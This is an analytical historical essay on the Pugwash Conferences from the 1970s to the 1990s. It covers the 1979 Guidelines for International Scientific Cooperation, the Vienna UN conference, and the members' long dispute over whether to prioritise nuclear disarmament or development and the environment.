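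The Madras conference produced two proposals for Pugwash itself. One was to survey Pugwash scientists, in several rounds, about where a joint research effort might help poor countries within a reasonable time. Possible answers included pest-resistant crops, cheap sanitation, and vaccines against parasitic infections. The other came from Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, who suggested in her welcoming speech that Pugwash write a code of behaviour for international scientific co-operation, as it had for technology transfer.

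The survey would have drawn on Pugwash's large number of good scientists in many fields, a resource diplomats lacked. But Kaplan warned that Pugwash could not afford it without outside money. In April 1978 participants at a workshop in Rabat, Morocco, heard that there was neither the time nor the staff to do it properly, and settled for a simple questionnaire. They also considered collecting scientists' good and bad experiences of past joint projects, but decided that this too was beyond Pugwash's capacity and noted that the UN already had such material in its files. Pugwash went ahead with Gandhi's proposal, which was much cheaper. As a result, its members wrote rules for scientific co-operation without first studying which kinds had worked.

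### Writing the Guidelines

Fourteen people met from 11 to 14 January 1978 at Badkhal Lake in Faridabad, near Delhi. Ten were from developing countries, including six from India, and none were from the Soviet Union or Eastern Europe. They worked from a paper by the Indian scientist B. M. Udgaonkar, then left the drafting to a committee of five: Udgaonkar, Oldham, Kaplan, the Egyptian pharmacologist Essam Galal and Miguel Wionczek of El Colegio de México, a research institute in Mexico City.

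The Rabat workshop reviewed the draft three months later. One of its 24 participants was on the staff of the upcoming Vienna conference. The conference also helped pay the fares of some members of the UN's advisory committee on science for development. These links gave Pugwash a direct route to the people it wanted to influence, but they also make it harder to tell who influenced whom.

Participants in Rabat also listed ten disputes they expected in Vienna, and Pugwash printed the list with its report on the workshop. Several of the disputes looked like misunderstandings. Poor countries that demanded "free access" to technology, for example, mostly wanted the right to buy it at a negotiated price, without political or economic barriers, but rich countries thought they wanted it for nothing. Poor countries also used "appropriate technology" to mean whatever mixture of technologies they judged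 right for themselves, while rich countries tended to take it to mean simple technology.

Private talks between scientists might have cleared up confusions like these, but they would have done less about another item on the list, rich countries' reluctance to help the more advanced developing countries, which might become their competitors. The participants meant only to point out the disagreements, not to resolve them. Even so, the list presented both sides' positions fairly, which made it closer than the Guidelines to what Pugwash did well.

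More than 60 scientists from 35 countries commented on the Guidelines, some of them at the Varna conference in Bulgaria that September. The Executive Committee, whose members disagreed about how much development work Pugwash should do, approved the final text in December 1978. It was sharper than the interim draft. The drafters dropped the opening sentence about science as "an instrument of global solidarity" and wrote instead that poor countries feared technology might become "an instrument of global domination". They also mentioned growing pressure to ban technology exports from developed countries "with market economies", but made no similar complaint about the Soviet bloc.

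Pugwash published the *Guidelines for International Scientific Cooperation for Development* in January 1979. The *Guidelines* said poor countries were at least as responsible for success as rich ones. Each government was to prepare a long-term plan for science and technology as part of its economic plan, with the help of its own scientists. It should not base its development on massive foreign aid, which the *Guidelines* called "unrealistic and counter-productive". The *Guidelines* also called for poor countries to do basic research, because otherwise their science would always depend on other people's.

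The rules for rich countries were more specific. Their funding agencies should support projects that matched the host country's priorities, and normally send the money through its national authorities. A local scientist should lead each project, or be trained to do so during the first phase. The host country should choose any foreign consultants, have priority in patenting the results and decide whether to release sensitive data. Research on drugs or pesticides should normally meet the standards of both countries. Visiting scientists should not use local colleagues to gather data mainly for research that benefited the visitors' own country.

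The drafters also suggested that governments consider requiring the local subsidiaries of foreign companies to place some of their research with local institutes, let their staff work there part-time and open their laboratories for training. They left commercial sales of technology to the UNCTAD code.

Many of the rules about research were sensible responses to real abuses. Scientists still complain of "helicopter research", in which visitors fly in, collect samples and publish the results without their local colleagues. The reliance on national plans was more doubtful, because it made sense only if a government's plan reflected what its people needed, and it gave ministries more control over foreign money. The drafters partly recognised this problem by making an exception for countries that suppressed their scientists, but other governments could also have bad plans. The Guidelines were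 also not binding, so funding agencies could ignore them.

### What the Group of 77 took from them

In May 1979 Kaplan wrote a newsletter editorial headed "Are We Heard?", because several correspondents had asked what became of Pugwash's submissions to the UN. He answered "sometimes", and gave the Guidelines as the best example. According to Pugwash, many of their recommendations had gone into the draft programme that the Group of 77 had adopted for Vienna. Kaplan thought a good number would very likely survive the negotiations with the rich countries.

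The claim is plausible. The participants in Rabat had wanted the interim draft sent urgently to the UN staff so that delegates could use it at the regional meetings before Vienna. But similar recommendations could have arisen without Pugwash. In April 1978 the same participants had predicted that poor countries would make self-reliance in science and technology the central issue of the conference. If the Group of 77 was going to ask for this anyway, Pugwash could have supplied some wording and detail, but not the main idea. The draft was also only one side's opening position.

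The programme that governments finally adopted covered much the same subjects as the Guidelines. It had sections on building up science in developing countries, changing the international pattern of scientific relations, and the UN's role and funding. Any document for such a conference would probably have had similar sections.

The Group of 77 wanted $2 billion to $4 billion from abroad, whereas the Pugwash drafters had warned poor countries against relying on massive aid. Wionczek complained that the Group of 77's members had not firmly committed themselves to building up science by their own efforts, which would have meant reforms at home and more spending. If he was right, they had accepted the obligations that the Guidelines set for rich countries but not those for themselves.

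Pugwash sent the conference a second document, on military technology, which 24 scientists had drafted at Baden, Austria, in March 1979. They estimated that military research took $25 billion a year, or 40 per cent of the world's spending on research and development. They proposed a tax on military spending, voluntary at first, to pay for development. They also proposed projects to move weapons scientists and factories to civilian work. The document was closer to Pugwash's original subject, but its economic evidence was weak. The drafters noted that West Germany, Japan, Bulgaria, Hungary and Poland spent little on their armed forces and had done well economically. This did not prove that low military spending was the reason, and Poland's economy shrank in 1979.

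### Vienna, August 1979

The United Nations Conference on Science and Technology for Development opened in Vienna on 20 August 1979, after nearly three years of preparation. Kaplan addressed it on 28 August. He recommended both Pugwash documents and warned that cuts in military spending would not automatically bring more aid, a point participants had already made at Udaipur. But he spoke too late to change much, because by Wionczek's account almost everyone except a few scientists had been reasonably satisfied with the likely outcome since the start of that week.

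In "The Meagre Results of UNCSTD", which Pugwash printed in its newsletter in January 1980, Wionczek judged the conference's contribution to science for development to be "close to nil". He found little of substance in the 50-page programme except a small fund, and called the rest "mere rhetoric". Governments had set no targets, made no concrete commitments and postponed the plan for carrying out the programme.

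Other accounts were more favourable. A British minister, asked in Parliament what the conference had concluded, mentioned a new intergovernmental committee and a study of long-term financing as well as the interim fund (Hansard, 1979). *Le Monde* described the result as a relative victory for the developing countries, and STEPS Centre credits the conference with several new commitments and institutions. Kaplan's view was closer to Wionczek's. In *The United Nations conference on science and technology for development* (1979), he reported agreement in principle on a global information system, but minimal progress on access to industrial information and patents.

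The fund's history supports Wionczek. The conference set a target of $250 million for the fund's first two years, a small fraction of what the Group of 77 had wanted. Contributions were voluntary, and governments gave far less. Western countries had also insisted that the UN Development Programme run the fund, so the new committee that developing countries had won set policy but had little control over the money. For most of their existence, the committee's policies and the fund's projects "remained separate", according to a UN review that STEPS Centre quotes.

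Wionczek attributed the meagre result to what each side wanted to avoid. The rich countries were in an economic crisis and did not want to reopen basic questions. They had also had an ugly confrontation with poor countries at an UNCTAD meeting in Manila in May, and they preferred a small fund to another confrontation. The Group of 77 was too weak and divided to fight. He wrote that everyone in the corridors knew from the first day that the group would accept any face-saving arrangement that included some new money. UN officials wanted a larger role in science and technology, so they too needed the conference to end in agreement.

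If this is right, better guidelines would not have helped much. The delegates had ideas about how to organize scientific co-operation, but governments were unwilling to pay for it, at home or abroad. East and West did not need a go-between either, because they disagreed as little about development as they had at Addis Ababa. Wionczek had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure, since he had helped to write the Guidelines and a success in Vienna would have reflected well on him.

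He was angriest about the agenda item on science and technology for the future. In Rabat, Pugwash members had called this item vital because they hoped it could lead to a shared view of future societies, as it did not raise immediate economic and political issues. In Vienna, delegates did not read the two reports the conference staff had commissioned on it. They improvised a working group to produce a short text while some 150 speakers spoke in the general debate. The text disappointed even those who wanted to get the item out of the way, and some of them suggested forgetting it.

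## The dispute over priorities, 1976 to 1982

While some members were drafting guidelines for the United Nations, others doubted that Pugwash should be doing so much of this kind of work. They had a chance to change course at the quinquennial conference in Munich in August 1977. Kaplan expected it to cover more subjects and draw more participants than any earlier conference. In December 1976 the Executive Committee had also discussed raising about 40 per cent more in grants and contributions for the central office, to cover several years of extra activity and rising costs.

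The next month Pugwash printed five essays on its future in the newsletter. Rotblat and Revelle wrote two of them. The other three writers came from communist countries: the Soviet physicist Moisei Markov, the Bulgarian metallurgist Angel Balevski, and the Polish biomedical engineer Maciej Nalecz, who chaired the Council.

### The essays of January 1977

Rotblat pointed out that other organizations discussed practically every problem Pugwash did, so he argued that it should work only where it had something unusual to offer. He thought Pugwash was unusual because its scientists came as individuals, without instructions. They were also "amateurs" with jobs to do, so they could not take on full-time projects and should mostly review the work of professional bodies and suggest new lines of inquiry. He thought disarmament suited them, and Pugwash had made its reputation in that field. In his view,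 Pugwash could also take up energy, development and the environment where they affected world security.

This test was looser than it sounds, because almost any shortage can contribute to a conflict and Rotblat did not say how strong the connection had to be. He even wrote that conflicts between North and South should concern Pugwash as much as those between East and West, to the extent that they threatened security.

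Nalecz conceded that the 1955 manifesto might now be too narrow a basis for Pugwash. But he thought taking up all the world's major problems had led to "great dissipation of effort" and duplicated the work of specialized agencies. He wanted Pugwash to concentrate on complete disarmament, including conventional weapons.

Balevski argued that Pugwash could discuss how the arms race affected development and how poverty affected world tension, but should leave development as such to better-qualified organizations. One working group at each conference might deal with subjects such as pollution, population growth or unemployment, mainly through their links to peace and disarmament. He refused to put North–South conflicts on the same level as East–West ones. In his view, Pugwash existed so that two social systems could look for common ground, and giving both kinds of conflict equal weight would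 change its purpose before it had achieved its aims.

The dispute was partly about who mattered. The communist countries were one of the two main parties in a discussion between East and West, but not in one between rich and poor. Revelle claimed that his Soviet colleagues still thought of Pugwash mainly as a dialogue between Soviet and American scientists, with everyone else present "for purposes of respectability".

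In his essay, Markov put weapons first and warned that more and more people could start a nuclear war by accident, through madness or on purpose. But he also called for a new world economic order in which science could provide productive work for everyone able to do it, though he did not explain how.

Revelle argued for a broad agenda in a talk to American and Canadian members in July 1976. He thought the Cold War had become "a tradition more than fact". In his view, the superpowers had so many nuclear weapons that fear of them paralysed both governments, and the main confrontation was now between rich and poor countries. Apart from the immediate danger in the Middle East, he considered food, population, resources and the environment the principal international problems.

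He then asked whether Pugwash could do anything unique or effective about these four problems, and whether trying weakened its work on nuclear war. He said Pugwash had more people who understood nuclear war than any comparable group, but most participants knew little about the newer subjects. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist, had told him that the people he knew in development usually did not come to Pugwash meetings.

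Revelle still favoured a broader Pugwash because he thought its essence was contact between scientists and politicians, whatever the subject. In his view, scientists could help invent institutions, as they had with the International Foundation for Science. They could encourage good people to work on poor countries' problems by treating those problems as exciting research. They could also clear up misconceptions between rich and poor countries, and educate themselves in the process.

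The foundation was an achievement, but Revelle did not explain why the rest of this work needed Pugwash. A national academy could also give prestige to crop research. Revelle and Rotblat largely agreed about what Pugwash members knew, but Revelle wanted them to learn new subjects and Rotblat wanted them to use the knowledge they had. Learning was a reasonable aim for the participants, but it gave governments little reason to listen to them.

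### Eight working groups in Munich

The Munich agenda was closer to Revelle's view. Four of the eight working groups dealt with nuclear arms, other arms, détente and the security of developing nations. The other four dealt with development; energy, resources and population; environmental hazards; and science and society. Pugwash printed the agenda, along with draft documents and working papers, in *Peace and Security in a Changing World* (1977).

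The draft statement of principles, by contrast, kept disarmament and related questions of security as Pugwash's "main preoccupation" and gave high priority to the links between peace, disarmament and development. It made the familiar point that disarmament could free money for development, and added that development would strengthen détente. It did not mention pollution or population growth, although both were on the agenda. A revised version added the elimination of hunger to the list of tasks but did not change the order of priorities.

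The principles and the agenda did not strictly contradict each other, because a main preoccupation does not have to fill half the programme. The Council's conduct is a better guide to its priorities. Its closing declaration, preserved with papers from the previous year's conference in Pugwash's *Disarmament, Security and Development* (1976), was entirely about weapons. The Council condemned the neutron bomb, a small hydrogen bomb designed to kill mainly by radiation, warned about reports that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test, and called on heads of government to halt and reverse the arms race. It put the conclusions on development, energy and the environment in a much longer statement that summarized the work of all eight groups.

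The members also received a draft paper on working methods. It recommended that Pugwash take up a topic "only if we have something to say on it", and not because it felt it ought to say something. The paper proposed giving development more time when a conference met in a developing country, but otherwise choosing topics mainly by how much Pugwash could contribute. It also recommended starting work on an agenda two conferences ahead, and having the Council reject any symposium whose topic was diffuse or whose organizers could not guarantee enough experts.

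This was a better rule than the Oxford condition of 1972, which excluded subjects that others were already dealing with, even if they were doing it badly. But the drafters did not name anyone to judge whether a conference group had something to say. The rule also came too late to affect the Munich programme, which the Executive Committee had approved the previous December.

### A background paper on energy

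Each group's first-named convener had to write a background paper for its discussion. Eberhard Leibnitz, a chemist at the East German Academy of Sciences, wrote the paper on energy, resources and population. He began by observing that the literature had become immense and that published figures could differ by as much as 100 per cent. An author's own position often determined an article's conclusions. Leibnitz therefore listed the problems that appeared in almost all the publications "without attempting to evaluate them", and left the evaluation to the group.

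Estimates that differ by a factor of two need explaining. They may be based on different deposits or prices, or shaped by the conclusions their authors wanted. Leibnitz suspected the last of these but gave no examples. His own judgments were mostly general. He expected coal to be the main alternative to oil and nuclear power for some time. He did not think sun and wind could yet replace them, partly because nobody had solved the problem of storing their energy. His last of six topics was whether to define maximum levels of consumption, which he thought would be very difficult to discuss without special studies.

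Under the rule in the draft on working methods, this paper was a poor reason to hold a discussion. It is weaker evidence of what the participants knew, because the agenda required one chemist to cover power stations, mining, the law of the sea, population, farming and consumption. Few people could have evaluated the figures for all these subjects. Leibnitz also had good reason to leave the judgments to a group that might include specialists.

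The group did much better than its background paper. It concentrated on energy and dealt with population growth mainly in a single clause, only six years after Alfvén had asked Pugwash to treat it as a threat to the whole world. Its members wrote that the world was not about to run out of energy, but they were concerned that economies seemed to need more of it while its price and the environmental and political harm it caused were rising. They wanted poor countries to account for most of the growth in energy use and rich ones to rely more on efficiency.

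Most members also wanted to postpone the large-scale use of breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume, because plutonium can also be used in bombs. They proposed an international authority that would hold a stockpile of reactor fuel, guarantee supplies to countries that agreed not to extract plutonium from their spent fuel, and oversee storage of the spent fuel. They recorded that a few colleagues disagreed. President Carter had already announced a similar American policy in April, but the proposal was specific enough for a government to use and drew on Pugwash's knowledge of weapons.

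The environment group admitted that it knew too little about every problem it discussed, and nothing at all about some. It still agreed unanimously that supporters of any project that might affect the global ecosystem should have to prove the project was compatible with that system, rather than leaving opponents to prove it was not. The group's examples included damage to the ozone layer and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, two dangers that later became central to environmental diplomacy. It conceded that such proof was extremely difficult to obtain, so governments could hardly have applied the principle literally.

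The development group offered fewer ideas of its own. It called for a new international economic order, as developing countries were already doing at the United Nations, and some members wanted poor countries to break with economies built mainly on exports. In a more practical paper submitted to the conference, M. Innas Ali of Bangladesh set out what a poor country needed to build up its science, including planning bodies, technicians and libraries. He suggested devoting no more than about a fifth of the research effort to basic science, roughly the share that members had proposed at Udaipur in 1964.

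By comparison, a paper on nuclear arms by the American political scientist John Steinbruner made a definite claim that other specialists could dispute. He argued that limits on the number and type of missiles had probably achieved most of what they could, and that negotiators should turn to how the two sides operated their forces. A handful of papers cannot show that the nuclear groups were always better informed. In the energy group, at least, the wide range of topics seems to have harmed the preparation more than the discussion.

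### An agreement to disagree

Kaplan came to a similar view the next year. He wrote in Pugwash's January 1979 newsletter that people had criticized the papers at previous conferences, and that the wide range of topics was part of the difficulty. The narrower symposia and workshops had less of this problem.

Kaplan reported that the Executive Committee, meeting in Geneva in mid-December 1978, approved the Guidelines. The members could not agree on how much weight to give the development of poor countries relative to arms control and disarmament, or on how far Pugwash should "go public". They put off both questions, hoping to have a better answer by their next session, in Vienna the following March. Kaplan did not say who had taken which side.

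The committee found it easier to agree on procedure. At the next annual conference, in Mexico City in July 1979, groups would discuss only those agenda items on which they had experts present and a paper that set out the arguments adequately. This gave conveners a practical way to apply the Munich rule, since they could see in advance whether a good paper had arrived.

A major theme in Mexico was the security of developing countries, which people on both sides of the argument could support. The Mexican members were making an unusual effort to find specialists in it. They did not have to search for experts on superpower security, because plenty would come anyway.

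### The symposium at Rehovot

Thirty people met at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, in May 1981 to discuss the future of Pugwash, which printed their papers that July. Several participants thought Pugwash had strayed from its purpose. Shalheveth Freier, the Israeli host, complained that it was adding too many topics and participants, and choosing people to balance the countries represented rather than for their knowledge. He wanted fewer participants and a single mission of preventing nuclear war.

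Lindop reported that Nobel laureates had made up 12.5 per cent of participants at the annual conferences in Pugwash's first five years, but about 2 per cent from 1972 on. Among newcomers, the share of physical scientists had fallen from 60 to 30 per cent, while that of social scientists had risen from 18 to 53 per cent.

The figures do not establish that the wider agenda caused this. A few laureates make up a much larger share of 22 people, the attendance in 1957, than of 223, the attendance in Munich. Discussions of arms control also needed political scientists. Lindop's example of a meeting with too few scientists was a workshop on nuclear missiles, at which more than half of those invited were not scientists.

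Rotblat contributed two essays, mainly to argue that participants should still come as individuals and meet in private. He wanted to raise the standard of discussion by commissioning papers and paying some experts' fares. He reluctantly proposed funding this by diverting about half of what Pugwash spent on air fares for participants from developing countries. He considered a high standard more important than having scientists from many countries. The cut would have excluded some people with first-hand knowledge of poor countries from discussions of development. Rotblat acknowledged that he did not know enough about those countries' problems to advise on Pugwash's work on them.

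He also admitted that the period when many members were experts on nuclear weapons had "long passed". Most were now pure academics who could not judge the claims that weapons designers made for new projects. He wanted independent scientists to study the subject in depth again. If he was right, the usual case for concentrating on nuclear weapons was weaker, because Pugwash members would have to educate themselves about missiles, much as Revelle had wanted them to do about food and population.

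Uzi Smilansky, an Israeli physicist, took the Munich rule further than was probably intended. He thought Pugwash should deal only with difficult problems on which it had a new approach, and he was not convinced that nuclear arms still met that condition. He considered nuclear war the most awesome problem facing humanity, but he thought Pugwash should return to it only when it had something new to contribute. He was equally doubtful about the work on technology for poor countries, because he knew of no new ideas that had come out of it. He preferred that Pugwash study the conflicts of interest that might set off a nuclear war. The Israeli members had proposed a workshop on the danger to world security from the quest for oil, but the Executive Committee had turned it down.

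Smilansky was right to apply the same standard to both subjects, but novelty is too narrow a measure for private talks between adversaries. Rotblat recalled that many American scientific bodies had suspended relations with the Soviet Union after it sent troops into Afghanistan in December 1979, and that Pugwash was perhaps the only group to keep the debate going. Such contact could be valuable even if nobody had a new idea, but this was less true of the talks on development.

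Samuel Okoye of the University of Nigeria dissented most strongly. He argued that nuclear war mainly worried people with comfortable lives to lose. To someone already living with drought and hunger, he wrote, nuclear war would be one more disaster, and he quoted an Igbo proverb, "he who is already on the ground need fear no fall". He argued that if Pugwash wanted to speak for mankind, it had to work on what most people wanted, a better life. He added that injustice and instability led governments to arm, so working on them would be prevention instead of cure.

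Okoye explained well why many people did not share Pugwash's priorities, but he underestimated what a nuclear war could do to those people. Beginning in 1982, scientists calculated that smoke from the resulting fires could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests in countries far from the fighting. Like earlier arguments of its kind, his argument about prevention also did not show that Pugwash could do much about injustice.

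Most participants wanted Pugwash's principal concern to remain the avoidance of nuclear war. They reasoned that nuclear war would be terrible for rich and poor countries alike, that fear of it gave everyone a motive to act, and that many other organizations were already working on development. They thought Pugwash should take up development mainly where it might lead to conflict, which was close to what Rotblat had proposed in 1977. However, the meeting did not represent the membership well. Okoye was the only participant from Africa, and nobody came from Latin America or from any Asian country except Israel.

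### Missiles in Europe and the conference in Warsaw

By then events had done more than the essays to move Pugwash back towards nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a new medium-range missile that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles there from 1983 and to offer talks on limiting both sides' weapons. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan two weeks later, and the US Senate never voted on SALT II, the latest treaty to limit long-range missiles.

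Revelle's description of the Cold War as a tradition was now out of date. With official talks stalled, governments and scientists again had a use for unofficial ones, which were what Pugwash did best. It began a series of workshops on nuclear forces in Europe. The fourth, in Geneva in May 1981, brought together 24 people from 13 countries, including generals from West Germany, France and Norway and an official of the Soviet Central Committee. They discussed whether the Soviet Union might pause its deployment of SS-20s for a limited time, and extend the pause if NATO held back its own missiles. Nobody at Rehovot had described a comparable opportunity for Pugwash to work on development.

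The agenda had shifted by the time of the 1981 conference in Banff, Canada. The table compares the conference's working groups, as Pugwash listed them that October, with those in Munich.

| Subject | Munich, 1977 | Banff, 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and war | Nuclear arms control; non-nuclear arms control | Avoiding nuclear war; avoiding conventional war; negotiating arms limits |
| Relations between states | Coexistence and détente | Enhancing international security |
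| Developing countries | Security; development problems | Security |
| Energy and resources | Energy, resources and population | Energy, resources and international security |
| Environment | Global hazards | No group |
| Science and society | One group | No group |

Some of the old work continued under the new titles. The energy group in Banff began with three links to conflict: unequal access to energy, dependence on oil from a few regions, and the spread of nuclear weapons through nuclear power. The second link was close to the subject of the workshop the Israelis had failed to get. But the group then recommended a World Energy Organization within the United Nations, more money for energy in poor countries, and the joint development of international river basins. Members could have proposed most of this in the 1960s as development, without mentioning security.

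The group on developing countries had changed more. It discussed the arms trade, military governments and the spread of nuclear weapons, and mentioned development mainly as something that military spending held back. Its members did not repeat the Munich group's call for a new economic order.

The quinquennial conference met in Warsaw in August 1982, eight months after the Polish government had imposed martial law. For Pugwash's twenty-fifth anniversary, it issued a declaration against the nuclear arms race, which about a hundred Nobel laureates in the sciences signed. This did not reverse the decline that Lindop had measured, because signing a text takes much less time than attending a conference. It did show that eminent scientists would still publicly support Pugwash's original cause, though they might have found it harder to agree on a text about technology transfer.

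Work that did not depend on the annual conference was less exposed to this change. The chemical weapons specialists continued their own workshops, and the insect centre in Nairobi and the foundation in Stockholm had their own staff and donors. Work on population and the environment had no such base within Pugwash.

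## Environment returns, then weapons again, 1988 to 2026

The 1981 Banff conference had no working group on the environment. On 3 September 1988, after a conference in the Soviet resort of Dagomys, the Pugwash Council issued the Dagomys Declaration, which called environmental destruction a threat to civilization. The Council asked all scientists to widen their concerns to global environmental destruction and the poverty of a growing majority of people.

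In the declaration, Pugwash treated these as one problem. The Council argued that an unfair world economy kept many countries poor, and that poverty drove them to farm and manufacture in ways that ruined their land and water. Rich countries added to the damage by consuming too much. Growing energy use caused many of the effects, including climate change and acid rain. The Council expected rising seas, failed crops and forced migration to make conflicts more likely. It also considered the environmental damage a danger in itself, writing that it was already a fact and could lead to a massive catastrophe even without a nuclear war.

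The Council's most specific proposal was a complete end to the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons, to protect the ozone layer. Governments had agreed in Montreal in 1987 to halve their use of these chemicals, and in London in June 1990 they agreed to stop making and using them altogether. The chemical company DuPont had already announced in March 1988 that it would phase out its production, so the Council was joining a campaign that was already succeeding. The Council also wanted less use of fossil fuels, more renewable energy and far more reforestation, but gave no amounts or dates.

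The Council promised to address all this without reducing its commitment to arms reduction and the prevention of war. It did not explain how a conference of about a week could cover both.

The declaration came as fear of nuclear war was easing. The treaty abolishing medium-range missiles had taken effect in June, and Soviet troops were leaving Afghanistan. The Council did not give this as a reason, and wrote that the older dangers were as important as ever. But in 1983 it would have been hard to argue that scientists who worried about nuclear war had attention to spare for other problems. The environment was also in the news after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 and the discovery of the ozone hole. The Soviet position had changed too. In 1977 Bulgarian and Polish members had been among the strongest opponents of a wide agenda. By 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev was describing pollution and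 poverty as problems that capitalist and communist countries had to solve together, so members from the Soviet bloc had less political reason to object.

Pugwash followed the declaration with a series of workshops on the "Non-Military Dimensions of Global Security". The first met from 21 to 24 November 1989 at Suraj-Kund, near New Delhi. The Berlin Wall had opened twelve days earlier. The Executive Committee also met there and wrote "An Agenda for Presidents Bush and Gorbachev". The *International Herald Tribune* printed it the day before the two presidents met at Malta, under the name of the committee's chairman, the American physicist John Holdren. This statement got more space than the workshop in the main text of the next annual report, printed in October 1990.

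### Egham, 1990

The fortieth conference met at Egham, near London, from 15 to 20 September 1990. It drew 189 regular participants from 46 countries and 29 students and young scientists. Iraq had invaded Kuwait six weeks before, and the two German states were about to unite. Much of the discussion concerned the future of Pugwash, because Eastern and Western scientists no longer needed a go-between.

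Francesco Calogero, the Italian physicist who was now Secretary-General, gave his view in a report at the opening session. He accepted that environmental damage and poverty fell within Pugwash's remit, and said it had "a clear capability to intervene usefully" in both. But he thought it would be most unwise to do less about disarmament. The superpowers had made no sizable cuts in their nuclear arsenals, more countries might acquire nuclear weapons, and governments had not yet finished the treaties on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. For the first time, a better political climate had made Pugwash's main goals reachable. Calogero asked why it should give up working for them just then. (Some funders were already turning to other causes because they thought disarmament was nearly complete.)

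Events over the next few years supported his view. Governments signed the treaty on conventional forces in November 1990, the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991, and the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. If Pugwash had moved its specialists to other subjects in 1990, they would have had less to offer when governments were most willing to act.

Calogero's claim to equal competence was weaker. As evidence of what Pugwash could do about weapons, he cited a new book on verifying disarmament, in which American and Soviet authors had written every chapter together, some with European colleagues. For the environment and poverty, he mentioned only the new workshops. He also limited his advice to "the next few years". The advice depended on an opportunity, and would be much less relevant once governments had taken that opportunity or missed it.

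He then considered whether Pugwash should one day disband. Everyone surely agreed, he said, that it should do so as soon as it stopped being useful. Pugwash could debate this calmly because none of its officials had a job to protect. He himself worked for it almost full-time and would have preferred to do more physics.

Calogero predicted that scientists would play a growing part in world affairs, because governments would need sound advice on new technologies and because science, which is largely unconstrained by national borders, offered a model for co-operation between countries. These were good reasons for scientists to advise governments, but they could do that through academies and universities. Of Pugwash in particular, he said only that its mixture of expertise, informality and personal contact was likely to remain necessary, and he did not propose a way to tell when Pugwash had stopped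 being useful.

Rotblat, now president of Pugwash, faced this difficulty more directly in his closing address. He acknowledged that many organizations worked on the environment and poverty, so these problems alone did not justify keeping Pugwash. He also conceded that its channel between East and West, the main thing that had made it indispensable, had lost its importance. He argued for continuing because of how Pugwash worked. Scientists came from around the world, attended as individuals and debated without vested interests. He thought these habits had earned the respect that made the channel possible, and that Pugwash could now use them for other purposes.

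Rotblat had made a similar argument in 1977, but the end of the Cold War had weakened it, because by 1990 Russians and Americans could meet as individuals at an ordinary scientific congress. Pugwash's way of working was still unusual in places where officials from opposing sides refused to meet, such as much of the Middle East. Rotblat did not make that point at Egham, although Pugwash later acted on it.

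He suggested that Pugwash could now work openly to end all war, a goal its members had not dared to state before because it seemed too utopian. He also wanted it to help scientists everywhere teach the public a sense of loyalty to mankind. He admitted that most members preferred definite problems, such as how to detect a small hidden stock of plutonium, to the vague task of awakening scientists' consciences.

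### A formula for environmental damage

In its statement on Egham, the Council explained its view of the environment more exactly than it had at Dagomys. It treated environmental damage as the product of three quantities:

damage = population × output per person × damage per unit of output.

This is a version of a formula that Holdren developed with the biologist Paul Ehrlich in the early 1970s. If the population doubles and output per person triples, total output grows sixfold, so technology would have to cut the damage from each unit of output to a sixth to keep total damage constant. The Council therefore wanted countries to stabilize their populations, use energy more efficiently and switch to cleaner sources.

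The formula is true by definition, so it cannot show which of the three quantities is easiest to change. They also affect one another. Richer societies usually have fewer children, for example, so higher output per person may eventually slow population growth. But the formula helped the Council avoid the old quarrel over whether to blame poor countries' birth rates or rich countries' consumption, because it includes both.

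The Council thought the extra money and scientific talent that all this would need could plausibly come only from the military. Members had made the same argument about aid since Udaipur, and it had the same weakness, since governments could spend the savings on something else. They largely did so in the 1990s, when world military spending fell sharply and aid from rich countries also fell.

Pugwash therefore began two studies in 1990, one on abolishing nuclear weapons and the other on converting military work to civilian use. Rotblat wanted the second to concentrate on weapons laboratories such as Livermore and Los Alamos in the United States and Aldermaston in Britain. Their scientists could work out how to dismantle warheads and detect cheating because they knew the weapons best. He thought they could also do environmental research, which was realistic, since Livermore had set up a programme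 to compare climate models in 1989. This idea also gave Pugwash a task in environmental policy that suited physicists who knew about weapons.

Weapons and conflict still took up most of the programme at Egham. One of the eight working groups dealt with the environment and economic development, and another partly with inequality between countries. In the report of the group on changing ideas of security, the American physicist Richard Garwin noted that security also included health and economics, but that the group had concentrated on protecting countries from armed attack.

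### Berlin and the Nobel Prize

Nearly 300 people attended the next big conference, in Berlin in September 1992. Student Pugwash USA, in *Tough Questions* (1992), called it a significant departure because working groups discussed population and migration, economic disparity and environmental damage as well as disarmament. The Munich conference had discussed nearly all of these subjects fifteen years earlier, though they were new to a student in 1992.

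Ethnic war was a newer subject for Pugwash. The month before the Berlin meeting, 20 specialists from nine countries met in the village of Pugwash to discuss the violence in Yugoslavia and the former Soviet Union. They concluded that governments had to act before such conflicts turned violent, and that this might require a new definition of sovereignty. Ethnic conflict, which was outside both arms control and Pugwash's work on the environment and population growth, occupied the organization for the next ten years.

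In 1995 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded half of the Peace Prize to Rotblat and half to Pugwash for working to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international politics and eventually to abolish them. The focus on nuclear arms partly reflected the timing, fifty years after Hiroshima, forty years after the Russell–Einstein manifesto and just after France had resumed nuclear tests in the Pacific. The committee said it hoped the prize would encourage world leaders to try harder to get rid of nuclear weapons.

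The 1995 Nobel Peace Prize affected how Pugwash presented itself. Its December 2000 newsletter still had "Nobel Peace Prize 1995" on the cover. Because the prize was for nuclear disarmament, presenting itself this way gave Pugwash some reason to keep working on the subject. The prize does not establish that this was what Pugwash did best, since the committee had its own reasons for choosing nuclear weapons that year.

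### Wars of the 1990s

At Lillehammer, Norway, in 1997, the main dispute was over the plan to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to NATO. The Council's statement listed arguments against the plan. George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT who became Secretary-General that year, saw an extraordinary chance for Pugwash, because any one of NATO's 16 parliaments could stop the plan by voting no. He organized a workshop in Paris in May 1998 to persuade one of them to do so. By then the US Senate had already approved the plan by 80 votes to 19. In his final report, which Pugwash printed in 2002, Rathjens called the effort too little and too late.

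Pugwash then turned to when other countries should intervene to stop atrocities inside a state. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 dominated a workshop in Spain that July, and a new study group on intervention and sovereignty met in Venice in December. Its members included specialists in international law who were new to Pugwash. Rathjens regarded the work as unfinished. He pointed out that most interventions had gone badly, and that those in Somalia and Haiti had left both countries scarcely better off.

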